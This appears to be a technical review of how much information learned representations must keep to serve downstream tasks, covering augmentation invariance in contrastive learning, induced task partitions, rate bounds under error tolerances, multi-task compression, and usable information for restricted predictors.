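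To test whether the lost information matters, Wang and colleagues trained a SimCLR network to reconstruct its input as well as match views. They trained it on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained linear classifiers for other datasets. Adding reconstruction raised accuracy from 42.8% to 54.2% on flower species and from 29.5% to 33.7% on textures, but hardly changed it on CIFAR10 itself.

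With the larger and more varied ImageNet as training data, the gain on flowers shrank to one percentage point, from 93.5% to 94.5%. Augmentations therefore seem to do the most damage when a network learns from a narrow dataset and is then used on a different one. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from retained information, since reconstruction may also make existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

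### Training on a single kind of image

Labels can define an invariance too. A classifier for tissue types does not need to record that its input is a microscope image, because every training image is one. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a minimal sufficient representation discards features independent of those that determine the class. Detecting images that do not belong in the dataset is a later task that needs such features.

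They tested this on 11 datasets, each with one kind of image, such as satellite pictures, leaves or playing cards. In one test they fine-tuned a network on images of colon tissue, then tried to detect images from eight other collections, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They measured the proportion of ordinary images that a detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the foreign ones.

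ReAct, a detector that uses the fine-tuned network, wrongly flagged 61.2%. Yang and colleagues then put a filter in front of it that compared each image with the training images, using features from DINOv2, a network trained on varied images. False alarms fell to 0.7%. But the DINOv2 features also lacked information that the fine-tuned network had kept. When used alone to detect unfamiliar types of colon tissue, they gave false alarms of 67.4%, compared with 39.0% for ReAct.

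Much of the failure, however, came from the detector, ReAct. Another detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, had a false-alarm rate of only 12.5% with the same fine-tuned network. The network must therefore have kept much information that ReAct did not use. The theorem also applies only to the training data, so it does not determine how a network responds to images unlike any it has seen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the lost information directly.

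### The case for discarding more

If keeping information were free, nobody would need invariance. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, argue that two views should share as little information as possible, provided that each still contains everything the input says about the label:

minimise I(V₁;V₂), subject to I(V₁;Y) = I(V₂;Y) = I(X;Y).

Information irrelevant to the label can make a classifier generalise worse and need more examples. It can also displace useful information during training. Tian and colleagues showed this with videos of a digit moving across a background photograph. They chose which of three properties the two views shared, trained a contrastive model, and tested it on all three. Random guessing gives an error of about 90% on both the digit and the background.

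| Shared by the views | Digit error | Background error | Position error, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

When the views shared only the digit, the representation was almost useless for identifying the background, as the floor predicts. But when they shared all three properties, the network learned the background and little about the other two. In theory, sharing more cannot make the best representation worse. However, the background was probably enough to pick out the matching view, so learning the other properties would have done little to reduce the contrastive loss.

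Stronger augmentations also helped on real photographs. Tian and colleagues used a new set of augmentations to reach 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with the same network architecture. But augmentations could also be too strong, since accuracy typically rose and then fell as the views shared less information.

This argument requires knowing the task. Tian and colleagues also took STL10 photographs in a format that separates brightness from colour, and trained a network to recombine the channels so that the resulting views shared less information. When the network had no labels, this lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. When it had 5,000 labelled images to help it learn which information to preserve, accuracy was 87.0%.

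Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, state the underlying assumption as an inequality. If S is the second view, they require

I(X;Y|S) ≤ ε

for some small ε, and prove that a representation learned from the shared information then loses at most ε bits about the target. The left side is the same quantity as in the result of Wang and colleagues. The two groups therefore agree on the mathematics and disagree about how large this number usually is. Tsai and colleagues argue that augmentations change an image's style and that tasks depend on its content. They name exceptions, such as adding so much noise that it hides the object.

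One test used handwritten characters, with another person's drawing of the same character as the second view. ε is zero for recognising the character, because either drawing identifies it, but it could be large for recognising who drew it. A designer who doesn't know the future tasks cannot measure ε, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of how people will use the data.

### When harmless changes add up

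An invariance can also cover far more than the designer intended. The theorem of Dubois and colleagues requires an equivalence relation, which puts all inputs linked by a chain of harmless changes in one class. Changing a picture's brightness by one level out of 256 is harmless, but 255 such changes turn black into white, so a black picture and a white one would fall in the same class.

Heavy crops create similar chains between different objects. Photographs of a dog and a crab on the same beach may both yield crops that show only sand. If two photographs count as equivalent whenever they can produce the same crop, these two are equivalent. Another crop might link the crab to a fishing boat. Once chains connect all the photographs, there is a single class, and both H(M(X)) and the guaranteed rate are zero. The theorem is still true, but the only invariant tasks left are those for which the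 photograph gives no information.

The equivalence relation ignores how likely the augmentation is to link two images. Suppose images fall into ten equally common categories. An augmentation replaces each image with a random member of its category 999 times in 1,000, and with a blank patch otherwise. Every image can become the blank patch, so all images are equivalent and the rate falls from 3.32 bits to zero. Yet the augmented image still contains 3.319 bits about the original, and predicting the category from it adds only 0.0033 bits of excess risk.

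Some theories also assume that invariance to small changes extends to large ones. *An Analysis of Self-supervised Pre-training with Dependent Samples* (2026) starts from augmentations that shift an image's features without affecting the prediction. It then assumes that later tasks ignore shifts of any size in that direction.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, avoid the problem by using overlap probabilities. They treat augmented images as points in a graph and give the link between a and a′ the weight

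w(a,a′) = Σₓ p(x) p(a|x) p(a′|x).

The weight of the link between a and a′ is the probability that two independent augmentations of one random original produce a and a′. If two categories only rarely share a crop, the link it creates between them has almost no weight.

Their guarantee depends on two numbers, α and ρₘ. The first, α, bounds the error of the best guess of an image's category from one augmented copy. The second, ρₘ, measures how hard it is to divide the graph into m groups. Each group has a probability that a second augmentation of the same original falls outside it when the first falls inside. The largest of these probabilities is the division's score, and ρₘ is the lowest score over all divisions into m groups. If the graph has ten tight clusters, ρ₁₀ is small, but ρ₁₁ is large because an eleventh group requires breaking up a cluster.

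For the best representation with k numbers under their contrastive loss, where k is at least twice the number of categories, HaoChen and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's error is at most of order

α/ρₘ², with m = k/2 rounded down,

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. In the blank-patch example, α is 0.0009 and ρ₁₁ is about one half. With 22 numbers, the error bound is therefore proportional to 0.0036. The rare link that reduced the guaranteed rate to zero has only a small effect here.

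Chains within a category are useful. Two very different photographs of French bulldogs may have no crop in common, but a series of other bulldog photographs can connect them. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that without such links, an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss by giving both augmented copies of each image the same features while scattering different images at random. Classification is then little better than chance. Stronger augmentations add links within categories, and eventually also between them.

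The graph theory explains why training with heavy crops can work even though the corresponding equivalence relation would put everything in a single class. It does not replace H(M(X)), because it limits how many numbers the representation contains rather than how many bits it takes to store them, and nobody can calculate α and ρₘ exactly for all photographs.

### Ways to keep the information

**Storing the transformation separately.** If the encoder can split an input into its class and its position within the class, the position takes H(X|M(X)) bits to store. The usual image augmentations need few bits. One of four rotation angles takes at most 2, and the six finely graded changes in the earlier photograph example take at most 96. A designer who is unsure whether orientation will matter should probably keep it. This approach is impractical for captions, because the details that a caption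 omits take millions of bits.

Photographs have no standard version from which to measure the transformation, so a network has to learn to describe it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) appends this description to the features of an image classifier. The classifier's outputs stay exactly the same, but a linear predictor can recover the transformation much more easily. Accuracy on the original task therefore doesn't show whether the representation contains the information another task will need.

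Xiao and colleagues gave their network one output that ignores all the augmentations and, for each augmentation, another output that ignores every augmentation except that one. To train the output that keeps rotation, they counted two copies of a photograph as a match only if both were rotated by the same angle. Later users can choose which outputs to use. In the comparison on 1,010 species, the combined outputs gave 45.9% accuracy, against 43.4% for an ordinary model with the same augmentations and extra output layers. The advantage was small, but unlike the ordinary model, this design protects information about each augmentation.

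*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) instead adds a variable r that describes how two paired views differ, so that the main representation need not treat them as identical. However, r could record trivial pixel changes, which would make matching the views too easy. To prevent this, the method can compute r from the first view and a third one, made by augmenting the second view again. Then r can still describe a lasting difference, such as a change of pose, but is less useful for matching the random pixel changes in the second view.

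*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes how a designer who knows which representation they want can derive the augmentation that makes certain kernel models learn it.

**Keeping the original** removes the floor for every task but saves no storage. It can still save time and reduce the amount of data sent if most users need only the small representation. An archive can keep M(X) in fast storage and the remaining H(X|M(X)) bits in slower, cheaper storage. In theory, this split adds no bits, so the total is still H(X). In the car example, the fast part takes 3 bits per picture and the slow part 0.469, if the archive codes many pictures jointly. Someone who asks about colour has to wait for the slow part but can still get the answer.

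## What if no symmetry defines the tasks?

Designers often have only a list of the tasks they expect, with no symmetry behind it. Such a list still defines an equivalence between inputs. Under log loss, two inputs are equivalent if every target in the family has the same probabilities for both:

x ~ x′ if p(Y|x) = p(Y|x′) for every target Y in the family.

The resulting classes form the induced partition, and C(X) labels the class of the input. If there are countably many classes, the lossless rate for the family is H(C(X)). The label is enough because it determines the probabilities of every target. It is also necessary. As with a single task, a lossless Z can merge only inputs that give the target the same probabilities. If Z is lossless for every task, it can merge only inputs in the same class, so it determines C(X).

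Suppose a database contains eight equally common animals: bat, eagle, sparrow, ostrich, salmon, whale, dog and cat. Users will ask whether an animal can fly and whether it is a mammal. The answers sort the animals into four classes: the bat alone, the eagle and sparrow, the ostrich and salmon, and the whale, dog and cat. Storing the class takes 1.91 bits, compared with 3 bits for the animal itself. If users may also ask whether the animal lives in water, the salmon separates from the ostrich and the whale from the dog and cat, and the rate rises to 2.5 bits. A new task can split classes but never merge them, so it never lowers the lossless rate.

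A known symmetry gives the partition without a list of tasks. If the family contains every invariant target, C(X) is a relabelling of the maximal invariant M(X). If it contains only some of them, the partition may be coarser.

With a positive tolerance δ, the partition no longer determines the rate. In a full invariant family, each bit of tolerance saves only one bit of storage, because predicting the class label is itself one of the tasks. A list of tasks may include no task nearly as hard as that. The list's rate is at most H(C(X)) − δ, or zero if δ is larger than H(C(X)), but it can be far lower, as in the example of predicting one randomly picked coin flip.

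### Training text as a list of tasks

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies the induced partition to language models. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, called the context. Each context counts as a task, and the mixture of contexts in the training data is the "task ecology". The inputs are states of the world, which affect how probable each next token is.

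Dalla Riva proves that a representation allows the lowest possible loss exactly when it merges only states that give the same next-token probabilities in almost all training contexts. The simplest such representation puts all states that share these probabilities into one class and keeps only the class each state belongs to. In one check, the states were languages and the contexts came from translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. As the set of tasks grew, the number of classes rose from 1 to 2, 3 and 5, and the excess loss from merging states matched the formula.

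The theorem describes the best possible predictor, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find this partition. It also covers only the training contexts. If people later use a model in contexts that separate two merged states, the loss cannot reach its minimum, just as when a task breaks an assumed invariance.

Language models minimise an average loss over contexts, whereas the tolerance δ limits the loss on the worst task. This difference doesn't matter for lossless prediction, because excess risks are never negative, so their average is zero only if every task with positive weight has zero excess risk.

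### Tasks announced after the data are stored

For a positive tolerance δ, Soltanalian defines the minimum rate directly as the lowest I(X;Z) at which every task in the family has excess risk at most δ. Users choose among finitely many actions, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the encoder must produce Z before the task is known.

To find this minimum, Soltanalian replaces the input with a record of regrets. The regret of an action is its expected loss given the input, minus the expected loss of the best action for that input. Suppose one user of the weather station guesses whether it will rain and another decides whether to cancel an outdoor event, with the same losses as before. The table gives the regret of each action.

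| Sky | Guess rain | Guess dry | Cancel | Go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.286 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.143 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0.857 | 0 |

Someone who has only Z chooses the action with the lowest average regret given Z. The excess risk is the expected value of this lowest regret. If Z merges A, B and C, the average regret is 0.048 for cancelling and 0.190 for going ahead, so the event planner cancels. These skies occur three-quarters of the time, so the excess risk is 0.75 × 0.048 = 0.036.

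The excess risk on every task therefore depends only on the average record given Z. Soltanalian proves that one can replace any representation with this average record without changing the excess risk on any task or increasing the rate. The replacement removes details that affect no regret, such as the difference between A and B, as well as information about the regrets beyond their average.

The record contains more than the best actions. Rain is the best guess after both A and C, but the penalty for guessing dry is 0.8 after A and only 0.2 after C. If a few mistakes are allowed, it is better to make them after C. This difference is irrelevant at zero tolerance if guessing is the only task, but it can affect the rate at a positive tolerance.

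Soltanalian's coding theorem shows that actual codes can approach this minimum. The encoder compresses a long block of independent inputs before one task is announced, and the user then performs that task on every input in the block. The proof uses a finite list of tasks that closely approximates all the others, which is why the family must be compact, and then applies ordinary coding with several distortion limits at once.

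### Ten bits and three kinds of question

Families with the same lossless rate can have very different rates once users tolerate some errors. Suppose the input is ten independent fair bits and users accept a wrong answer 10% of the time.

If they may ask for any one of the ten bits, the rate is

10(1 − h(0.1)) = 5.31 bits,

where h(p) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An encoder reaches this rate by flipping each bit independently with probability 0.1.

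Soltanalian compares this with a family of tasks that can be pictured as 512 lamps, one of them faulty. One bit gives the position of a switch, and nine more give the number of the faulty lamp. When the switch is on, every lamp is on except the faulty one, and when it is off, only the faulty lamp is on. Each task is to say whether a particular lamp is on. The answers for all 512 lamps reveal both the switch position and the faulty lamp, so answering without error still takes 10 bits. But the switch position alone gives the correct answer for any given lamp 511 times out of 512. If 10% errors are allowed, a noisy copy of the switch position is enough, and storing it takes 0.536 bits. No code with that error rate can use less than 0.531 bits, the rate for a single fair yes/no question.

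A third family asks for parities, meaning whether the number of ones in a chosen group of bits is odd. Ten bits have 1,023 non-empty groups. Flipping each bit with probability 0.1 no longer works, since the parity of all ten bits would then be wrong 45% of the time. For k fair bits and all their parities, Soltanalian proves that

Rate(δ) = k − h(ε) − ε log₂(2ᵏ − 1), with ε = 2δ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ),

for δ up to one half. The best encoder replaces the whole record with a random one with probability 2δ, without marking the replacement. A random record gives the wrong parity half the time, so every answer is wrong with probability δ. The stored record differs from the original with probability ε, because the random record is occasionally the same as the original. The two subtracted terms are the remaining uncertainty about the original: whether the record changed, and if so, which of the other 2ᵏ − 1 records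 was the original.

| Questions | How many | Bits for no errors | Bits for 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten bits | 10 | 10 | 5.31 |
| The parity of any group of bits | 1,023 | 10 | 7.28 |
| Any one of the 512 lamps | 512 | 10 | 0.531 to 0.536 |

For every question in the table, yes and no are equally likely, and every family distinguishes all 1,024 inputs. The rates differ because of how the questions overlap. Correlations between pairs of answers don't measure this overlap well. The 1,023 parities are pairwise uncorrelated, as are 1,023 independent fair bits, but with 10% errors the parities take 7.28 bits to store and the independent bits would take 543.

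For parities, hiding which records are wrong saves 0.72 bits compared with visibly erasing 20% of the records, which gives the same error rate but uses 8 bits. The saving is worthwhile only if users don't need to know which answers to distrust.

Overlap also affects how quickly the rate rises as the tolerance shrinks. Suppose an endless string of fair bits gives a point on a line, so that the first j bits place it in one of 2ʲ equal regions. A question at level j names some of these regions and asks for the switch position, with the answer reversed if the point is in a named region. Each level counts a quarter as much as the one before. Storing the switch position and the first j bits is enough to answer all questions up to level j. If a question may name only one region, each additional bit divides the remaining loss by eight, so halving the tolerance requires another third of a bit. If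 a question may name half the regions, each additional bit divides the loss by only four, so halving the tolerance requires another half a bit.

Soltanalian proves that no code improves on this by more than a constant number of bits. The result depends on how fast the fine questions lose importance. If level j has weight 1/j and questions may refer to half the regions, halving the tolerance roughly doubles the rate.

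### One encoder with several decoders

Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2025), in *A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression*, define the rate penalty of sharing an encoder as the rate that one encoder needs to meet a whole set of requirements, minus the rate for the most demanding requirement alone. In the ten-bit examples, one question alone needs 0.53 bits, so the rate penalty is 4.78 bits for single bits, 6.75 for parities and at most 0.005 for lamps.

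Their own requirements combine reconstruction with classification. Each decoder must produce a copy of the input that keeps the error below one limit and the uncertainty about a class below another. They prove that the penalty is zero if the input is a single normally distributed number, the class variable is also normal, and the error is measured as squared error. In this case, a copy accurate enough for the strictest requirement can serve all the others.

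Images are not single normally distributed numbers, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested trained networks, using 4.75 bits for handwritten digits and 30 bits for photographs of house numbers. They froze an encoder trained mainly for classification, then trained new decoders that put more weight on reconstruction. The reconstructions were about as accurate as those from networks trained from scratch for each balance. But when the encoder's original training had put little weight on classification, no new decoder could restore the lost classification accuracy. *Rate-Distortion-Classification Representation Theory for Bernoulli Sources* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the shared encoder's rate for biased coin flips.

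### When no finite rate is enough

If users may ask for any one of n independent fair bits, the rate at error tolerance δ is n(1 − h(δ)). With infinitely many bits, the rate is infinite for every δ below one half. The full input determines every bit, but predictions from any finite-rate representation are little better than guessing for some bits.

Soltanalian derives the exact floor on the worst excess risk for families in which every task has at most a fixed number of actions. The calculation includes the limits of sequences of tasks. As j grows, the question "what is bit j?" approaches one whose answer is a fresh coin flip. A predictor that sees the full input would be wrong half the time on that limiting question, but it is never wrong on the actual questions. The floor is the largest such gap between the error in the limit and the error on the actual tasks, which here is one half.

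If the family contains every task with finitely many actions, the floor depends only on how the input X is related to W, the state of the world that determines the losses. The floor is the largest probability, under the actual joint distribution of X and W, of any event that would have probability zero if X and W were independent.

For example, suppose a sensor reports the exact temperature 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. An independent reading would match a continuous temperature with probability zero, so the floor is 0.3. If the sensor instead always adds normally distributed noise to the temperature, any event with probability zero for an independent reading also has probability zero for the actual one, so the floor is zero. A finite representation can then perform as close as desired to the full reading on all these tasks at once. The impossibility result for continuous inputs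 therefore applies to exact measurements but not to those with ordinary noise.

The excess risk can depend heavily on the number of actions. Let W be an infinite string of fair bits, and let the input reveal each bit j independently with probability 1/j. For yes/no decisions, keeping the first 2,499 observations guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01, because later bits are revealed so rarely that even the full input would seldom help with questions about them. But the full input almost always reveals infinitely many bits, so a decision-maker who sees it and has enough actions can name a tiny group of states that almost certainly contains the true one. No finite-rate representation allows this, and the floor on excess risk across all finite numbers of actions is 1.

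### A separate tolerance for each task

A single δ treats all tasks alike, although users may care much more about some than others. For a finite list of tasks, Furutanpey and Bunte set a separate limit on the expected loss of each. The encoder outputs a set of predictions, one per task, and the minimum rate is the lowest mutual information between the input and this set that meets every limit. Ivry used a similar formula for questions about audio recordings.

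In the first example, a sensor has six equally likely readings, 0 to 5. One task is to predict whether the reading is at least 2, and another is to predict whether it is at least 3. The labels are noisy, so some errors are unavoidable. The table shows three ways to group the readings and how often each gives the wrong answer, not counting errors from label noise.

| Groups kept apart | Bits | Wrong on "at least 2" | Wrong on "at least 3" |
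|---|---|---|---|
| 01, 2345 | 0.918 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 01, 2, 345 | 1.459 | 0 | 0 |
| 01, 23, 45 | 1.585 | 0 | 1/6 |

The first grouping is the induced partition for the "at least 2" task alone, and the second is the partition for both tasks. The third takes the most bits but still fails on "at least 3", because it merges readings 2 and 3. If the second task were "at least 4" instead, the third grouping would be the right one. Intermediate tolerances have intermediate rates. For example, answering "at least 2" perfectly and "at least 3" with 5% errors takes 1.20 bits.

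Storing the two answers separately would take 1.918 bits, so joint storage saves 0.459 bits, which is the information each answer contains about the other. Soltanalian proves a general version for several task families. If the families depend on independent parts of the input, their rates add. Otherwise, sharing one representation can save at most the total correlation, which measures how far the families' regret records are from independent.

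Engineers often compress a feature computed by a neural network instead of the input. Furutanpey and Bunte show that this can raise the rate even when the feature determines the best prediction for every task. Suppose the input consists of a class (0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30) and a sign that is plus or minus with equal probability. The original task is to name the class with an error rate of at most 35%. An added task is to predict a noisy label whose most likely value is always the class. The lowest possible error rate on this task is 45%, and the user accepts up to 49.9%.

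For the original task alone, an encoder that has only the class needs no more bits than one that also has the sign. With both tasks, the encoder without the sign needs 0.819 bits and the one with it needs 0.635. The sign never changes the best prediction, but it changes how much a mistake raises the error probability on the added task. If the true class is 0 or 1, predicting 2 raises that probability by 0.60 when the sign is plus and by only 0.05 when the sign is minus. An encoder that has the sign can make more of its mistakes where the increase is small. This advantage disappears if the original task allows no errors, since both encoders must then store the class exactly, which takes 1.58 bits.

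Furutanpey and Bunte confirmed this with actual codes, which represented each block of 16 inputs by one of 8,192 codewords, a rate of 0.8125 bits per input. The codes that used the sign met both limits. No code that uses only the class can meet both at this rate, however long its blocks are.

Adding a task can also remove such an advantage. Suppose both tasks are to predict a noisy copy of one fair bit, and an observable confidence state makes the noise on the first task either 5% or 45%. With a 30% error limit, an encoder that uses the confidence state needs 0.337 bits for the first task, and one that ignores it needs 0.531. If the second task has the opposite noise levels and the same limit, both encoders need 0.531 bits, because mistakes about the bit that add little error to one task add a lot to the other.

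Furutanpey and Bunte's image experiments used 240 ImageNet categories that belong to 30 broader groups. They trained two compressors on the same early features of a ResNet-50 network. The first, trained to preserve only the 30 groups, used 0.198 bits per pixel. The second, trained to preserve the 240 categories as well, used 0.267. They allowed an accuracy loss of three percentage points on the groups and five on the categories. On test images, the second compressor stayed within both limits and the first exceeded both.

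The difference of 0.07 bits per pixel therefore does not cleanly measure how many extra bits the finer labels require, because the lower-rate compressor also failed at its own task. Both rates, about 9,900 and 13,400 bits per image, are also far above any theoretical minimum, since an encoder that ran the classifier itself could store both predicted labels in 13 bits.

Training for a few tasks doesn't necessarily destroy the information that others need. In a test on small photographs, a compressor trained only to preserve scores for 20 broad classes kept enough detail to identify 100 finer classes within the five-point allowance, once the researchers retrained the classifier on its output. On indoor scenes, compressors trained for depth and edges also met a moderate limit on labelling objects when averaged over three training runs, though only one run met the limits for all three tasks.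 This extra information is useful, but a designer cannot count on it unless the task that needs it is among the requirements.

### Average or worst case

Instead of a limit for each task, a designer can give each task t a weight πₜ and limit the average excess risk,

Σ πₜ (R[Yₜ|Z] − R[Yₜ|X]).

Stiles and Wornell (2026) study this criterion under log loss, where the tasks can be combined into one. The combined target is a pair consisting of a task, drawn at random according to the weights, and its answer. The information that Z contains about this pair is the weighted average of its information about each answer, so the information bottleneck applies directly.

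An average guarantee can give a rare task almost no protection, because an average excess of δ allows an excess of up to δ/πₜ on task t. For example, suppose the input is two fair bits, and the tasks are to predict the first bit, with weight 0.99, and the second, with weight 0.01. At an average tolerance of 0.01 bits, an encoder can drop the second bit and use a rate of 1 bit. A predictor for the second task can then only guess. If neither task may lose more than 0.01 bits, the required rate is 1.98 bits.

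Equal weights would also have given 1.98 bits. Soltanalian shows that a worst-case guarantee takes as many bits as an average one with the least favourable weights. This holds for losses between 0 and 1, under the conditions of the coding theorem, provided that some finite-rate encoder does strictly better than the tolerance on every task. For parities, equal weights are the least favourable, so an average error of 10% over the 1,023 questions takes the same 7.28 bits as an error of at most 10% on each.

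With an average criterion, the most important information to keep can change with the rate. Stiles and Wornell give an example with two independent, normally distributed numbers, each with its own task. The target is the number plus noise, and s is its signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the number divided by that of the noise. If the encoder spends r bits on the number, the excess log loss on its task is

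½ log₂(1 + s · 2⁻²ʳ).

At first, each bit of rate reduces this loss by nearly a bit. Once the stored copy is more precise than the noise in the target, further bits hardly reduce it.

One task has a weight of 255/256 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2¹⁶. The other is rare, with a weight of 1/256, but its ratio is 2³², so it can use much more precision. The best encoder divides its bits as follows.

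| Total bits | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 | 14 | 18 |

Training for one fixed Gaussian target (a noisy linear function of the input) cannot reproduce this reversal, because such a target always ranks directions in the same order. In this example, every such objective gives an average loss more than 5.67 times the minimum at either 8 or 32 bits, even if the encoder is retrained for each rate.

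The problem is much smaller when no task can use great precision. If every task's signal-to-noise ratio is at most 2 in every direction, Stiles and Wornell prove that one fixed objective stays within 16% of the minimum loss at every rate. The objective is a weighted average of what the tasks measure, so the designer still must know the tasks and their weights.

They also compared objectives on photographs of faces. A "specialist" encoder learned to preserve five attributes, such as wavy hair and high cheekbones, while a "generalist" learned to reconstruct features from an image network. The tests used four other attributes: smiling, eyeglasses, blond hair and youth. The specialist did better at budgets below about 21 bits, and the generalist did better above that. Across eight training objectives, 13 of the 28 pairs ranked differently at the smallest and largest budgets, so a comparison at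 one budget may not hold at another.

Stiles and Wornell tested whether priorities change with the rate by training encoders on simple pictures of shapes. The common task was to predict the horizontal position, and a rarer task that allowed more precision was to predict the vertical position. In all three training runs, the encoders kept the horizontal position more accurately at low rates and the vertical position more accurately above about 5.3 bits. When they swapped the two tasks, the effect reversed. The Gaussian formula also predicts a change at 5.3 bits, but the close agreement may be partly luck, since the measured rate is only an upper bound on I(X;Z).

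## Does keeping enough information ensure good predictions?

To check that their CLIP compressor allowed lossless prediction, Dubois and colleagues looked for images that shared a code but had different labels. They found none and inferred that the excess risk was zero. But a code that is useless for predicting the labels of new images would pass the same test. Suppose a hash function turns each of 1.4 million images, about as many as ImageNet contains, into a random-looking 60-bit number. There are about 10¹² pairs of images and 10¹⁸ possible numbers, so the chance that even one pair shares a number is less than one in a million. Each number therefore determines its image's label. But a classifier given the number for a new photograph could only guess the label, because the number is unrelated to what the photograph shows.

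The small sample is part of the problem, because over all possible photographs a 60-bit hash would produce many collisions and its true Bayes risk would be high. But even a low true Bayes risk doesn't ensure good predictions. An encrypted copy of each photograph has zero excess risk, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, yet an ordinary classifier would get almost nothing from it. Bayes risk doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract or how many examples a classifier needs to learn to extract it.

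Trained classifiers did almost as well with the CLIP codes as with uncompressed features on most datasets, which is better evidence for the codes. On STL10, even a linear classifier trained in one second was 98.7% accurate. Still, Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that compressed representations might be harder to learn from in other cases.

### Information that a predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only the information that a chosen set of predictors can extract. Let V be this set, for example all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest expected log loss that a predictor in V can reach from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information is

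I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

V must include predictors that ignore Z, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to the variance that linear regression explains.

For example, the number of heads in ten fair coin flips determines whether that number is odd, so it has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. If a linear forecaster receives the count as a single number, its log-odds can only rise or fall steadily with the count. Its best forecast is a probability of 0.5 every time, so the usable information is zero. A classifier that picks a cutoff and predicts "odd" on one side of it is right at most 62% of the time.

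If the forecaster instead receives the count as eleven numbers, with a 1 in the position for that count and 0 elsewhere, it can give each count its own probability. The usable information then rises to 1 bit, while the entropy is 2.706 bits in both formats.

Changing the format created usable information, although processing can never create mutual information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message has the same effect. A linear forecaster cannot convert the count into eleven numbers, so the usual argument that anyone with the original could do the processing themselves fails. The excess risk can therefore be negative when predictors are restricted. Here it is −1 bit for the eleven numbers compared with the single number.

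A format that is easy to use does not have to take more storage. A file can hold the compressed count, and a fixed decoder can expand it into eleven numbers before prediction.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough and its log probabilities are bounded, the estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same measure to compare representations.

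### A bottleneck for a chosen predictor

High usable information means that V contains a good predictor, but training on a limited sample may find a bad one. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for a single known task.

They want the representation to have as much usable information about the label as possible, while making it impossible for predictors in V to distinguish examples with the same label. To measure how far a representation is from this goal, one divides the dog photographs into random groups, does the same for the cats, and tests how well predictors in V can identify the groups. If N is such a random grouping, the decodable information bottleneck minimises

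−I_V(Z→Y) + β · (average of I_V(Z→N)).

Dubois and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and the representation meets both goals exactly, every predictor in V with the lowest training loss also has the lowest possible loss on new data. For example, if no predictor in V can distinguish one dog from another, none can do well on the training dogs and badly on new ones.

In practice, they trained an encoder with one output for the true labels and a few for random groups, and adjusted the encoder to make the groups harder to predict. They tested it on CIFAR10 by searching for the worst classifier that still fitted the training data. The table gives log loss on the test set, where lower is better.

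| How the encoder was trained | Worst classifier | Average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck | 1.41 | 1.38 |

The variational bottleneck limits I(X;Z) regardless of which predictors people will use. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did slightly better than the decodable bottleneck when the encoder and classifier were trained together, as is more usual. The gain in the table may therefore depend on freezing the encoder before training the classifier, as an archive would have to do.

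Dubois and colleagues also measured usable information about random groups in 562 convolutional networks. Its rank correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.47. The best alternative they tested, the sharpness of the minimum that training found, reached 0.39, although an earlier study had reported 0.48 for sharpness.

### When linear classifiers can solve every invariant task

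The decodable bottleneck needs labels for a known task. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, consider all invariant tasks whose labels the input determines. If there are K equivalence classes, they state three conditions for a representation to be ideal for linear classifiers:

- A linear classifier can identify the class of each input.
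- Equivalent inputs have the same representation.
- The representations span at least K − 1 dimensions.

A representation can identify every class and still not let a linear classifier solve every task. In one dimension, a yes/no linear classifier is a cutoff, so it cannot separate five heads from both four and six. In d dimensions, linear classifiers can produce every yes/no labelling of at most d + 1 points, so the eleven possible head counts need ten dimensions.

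The dimension condition needs a small correction, which is to subtract the average representation before measuring the span. The points (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) span two dimensions, and a three-way linear classifier can identify each of them. But they lie on one line, so no two-way linear classifier can separate the middle point from the other two.

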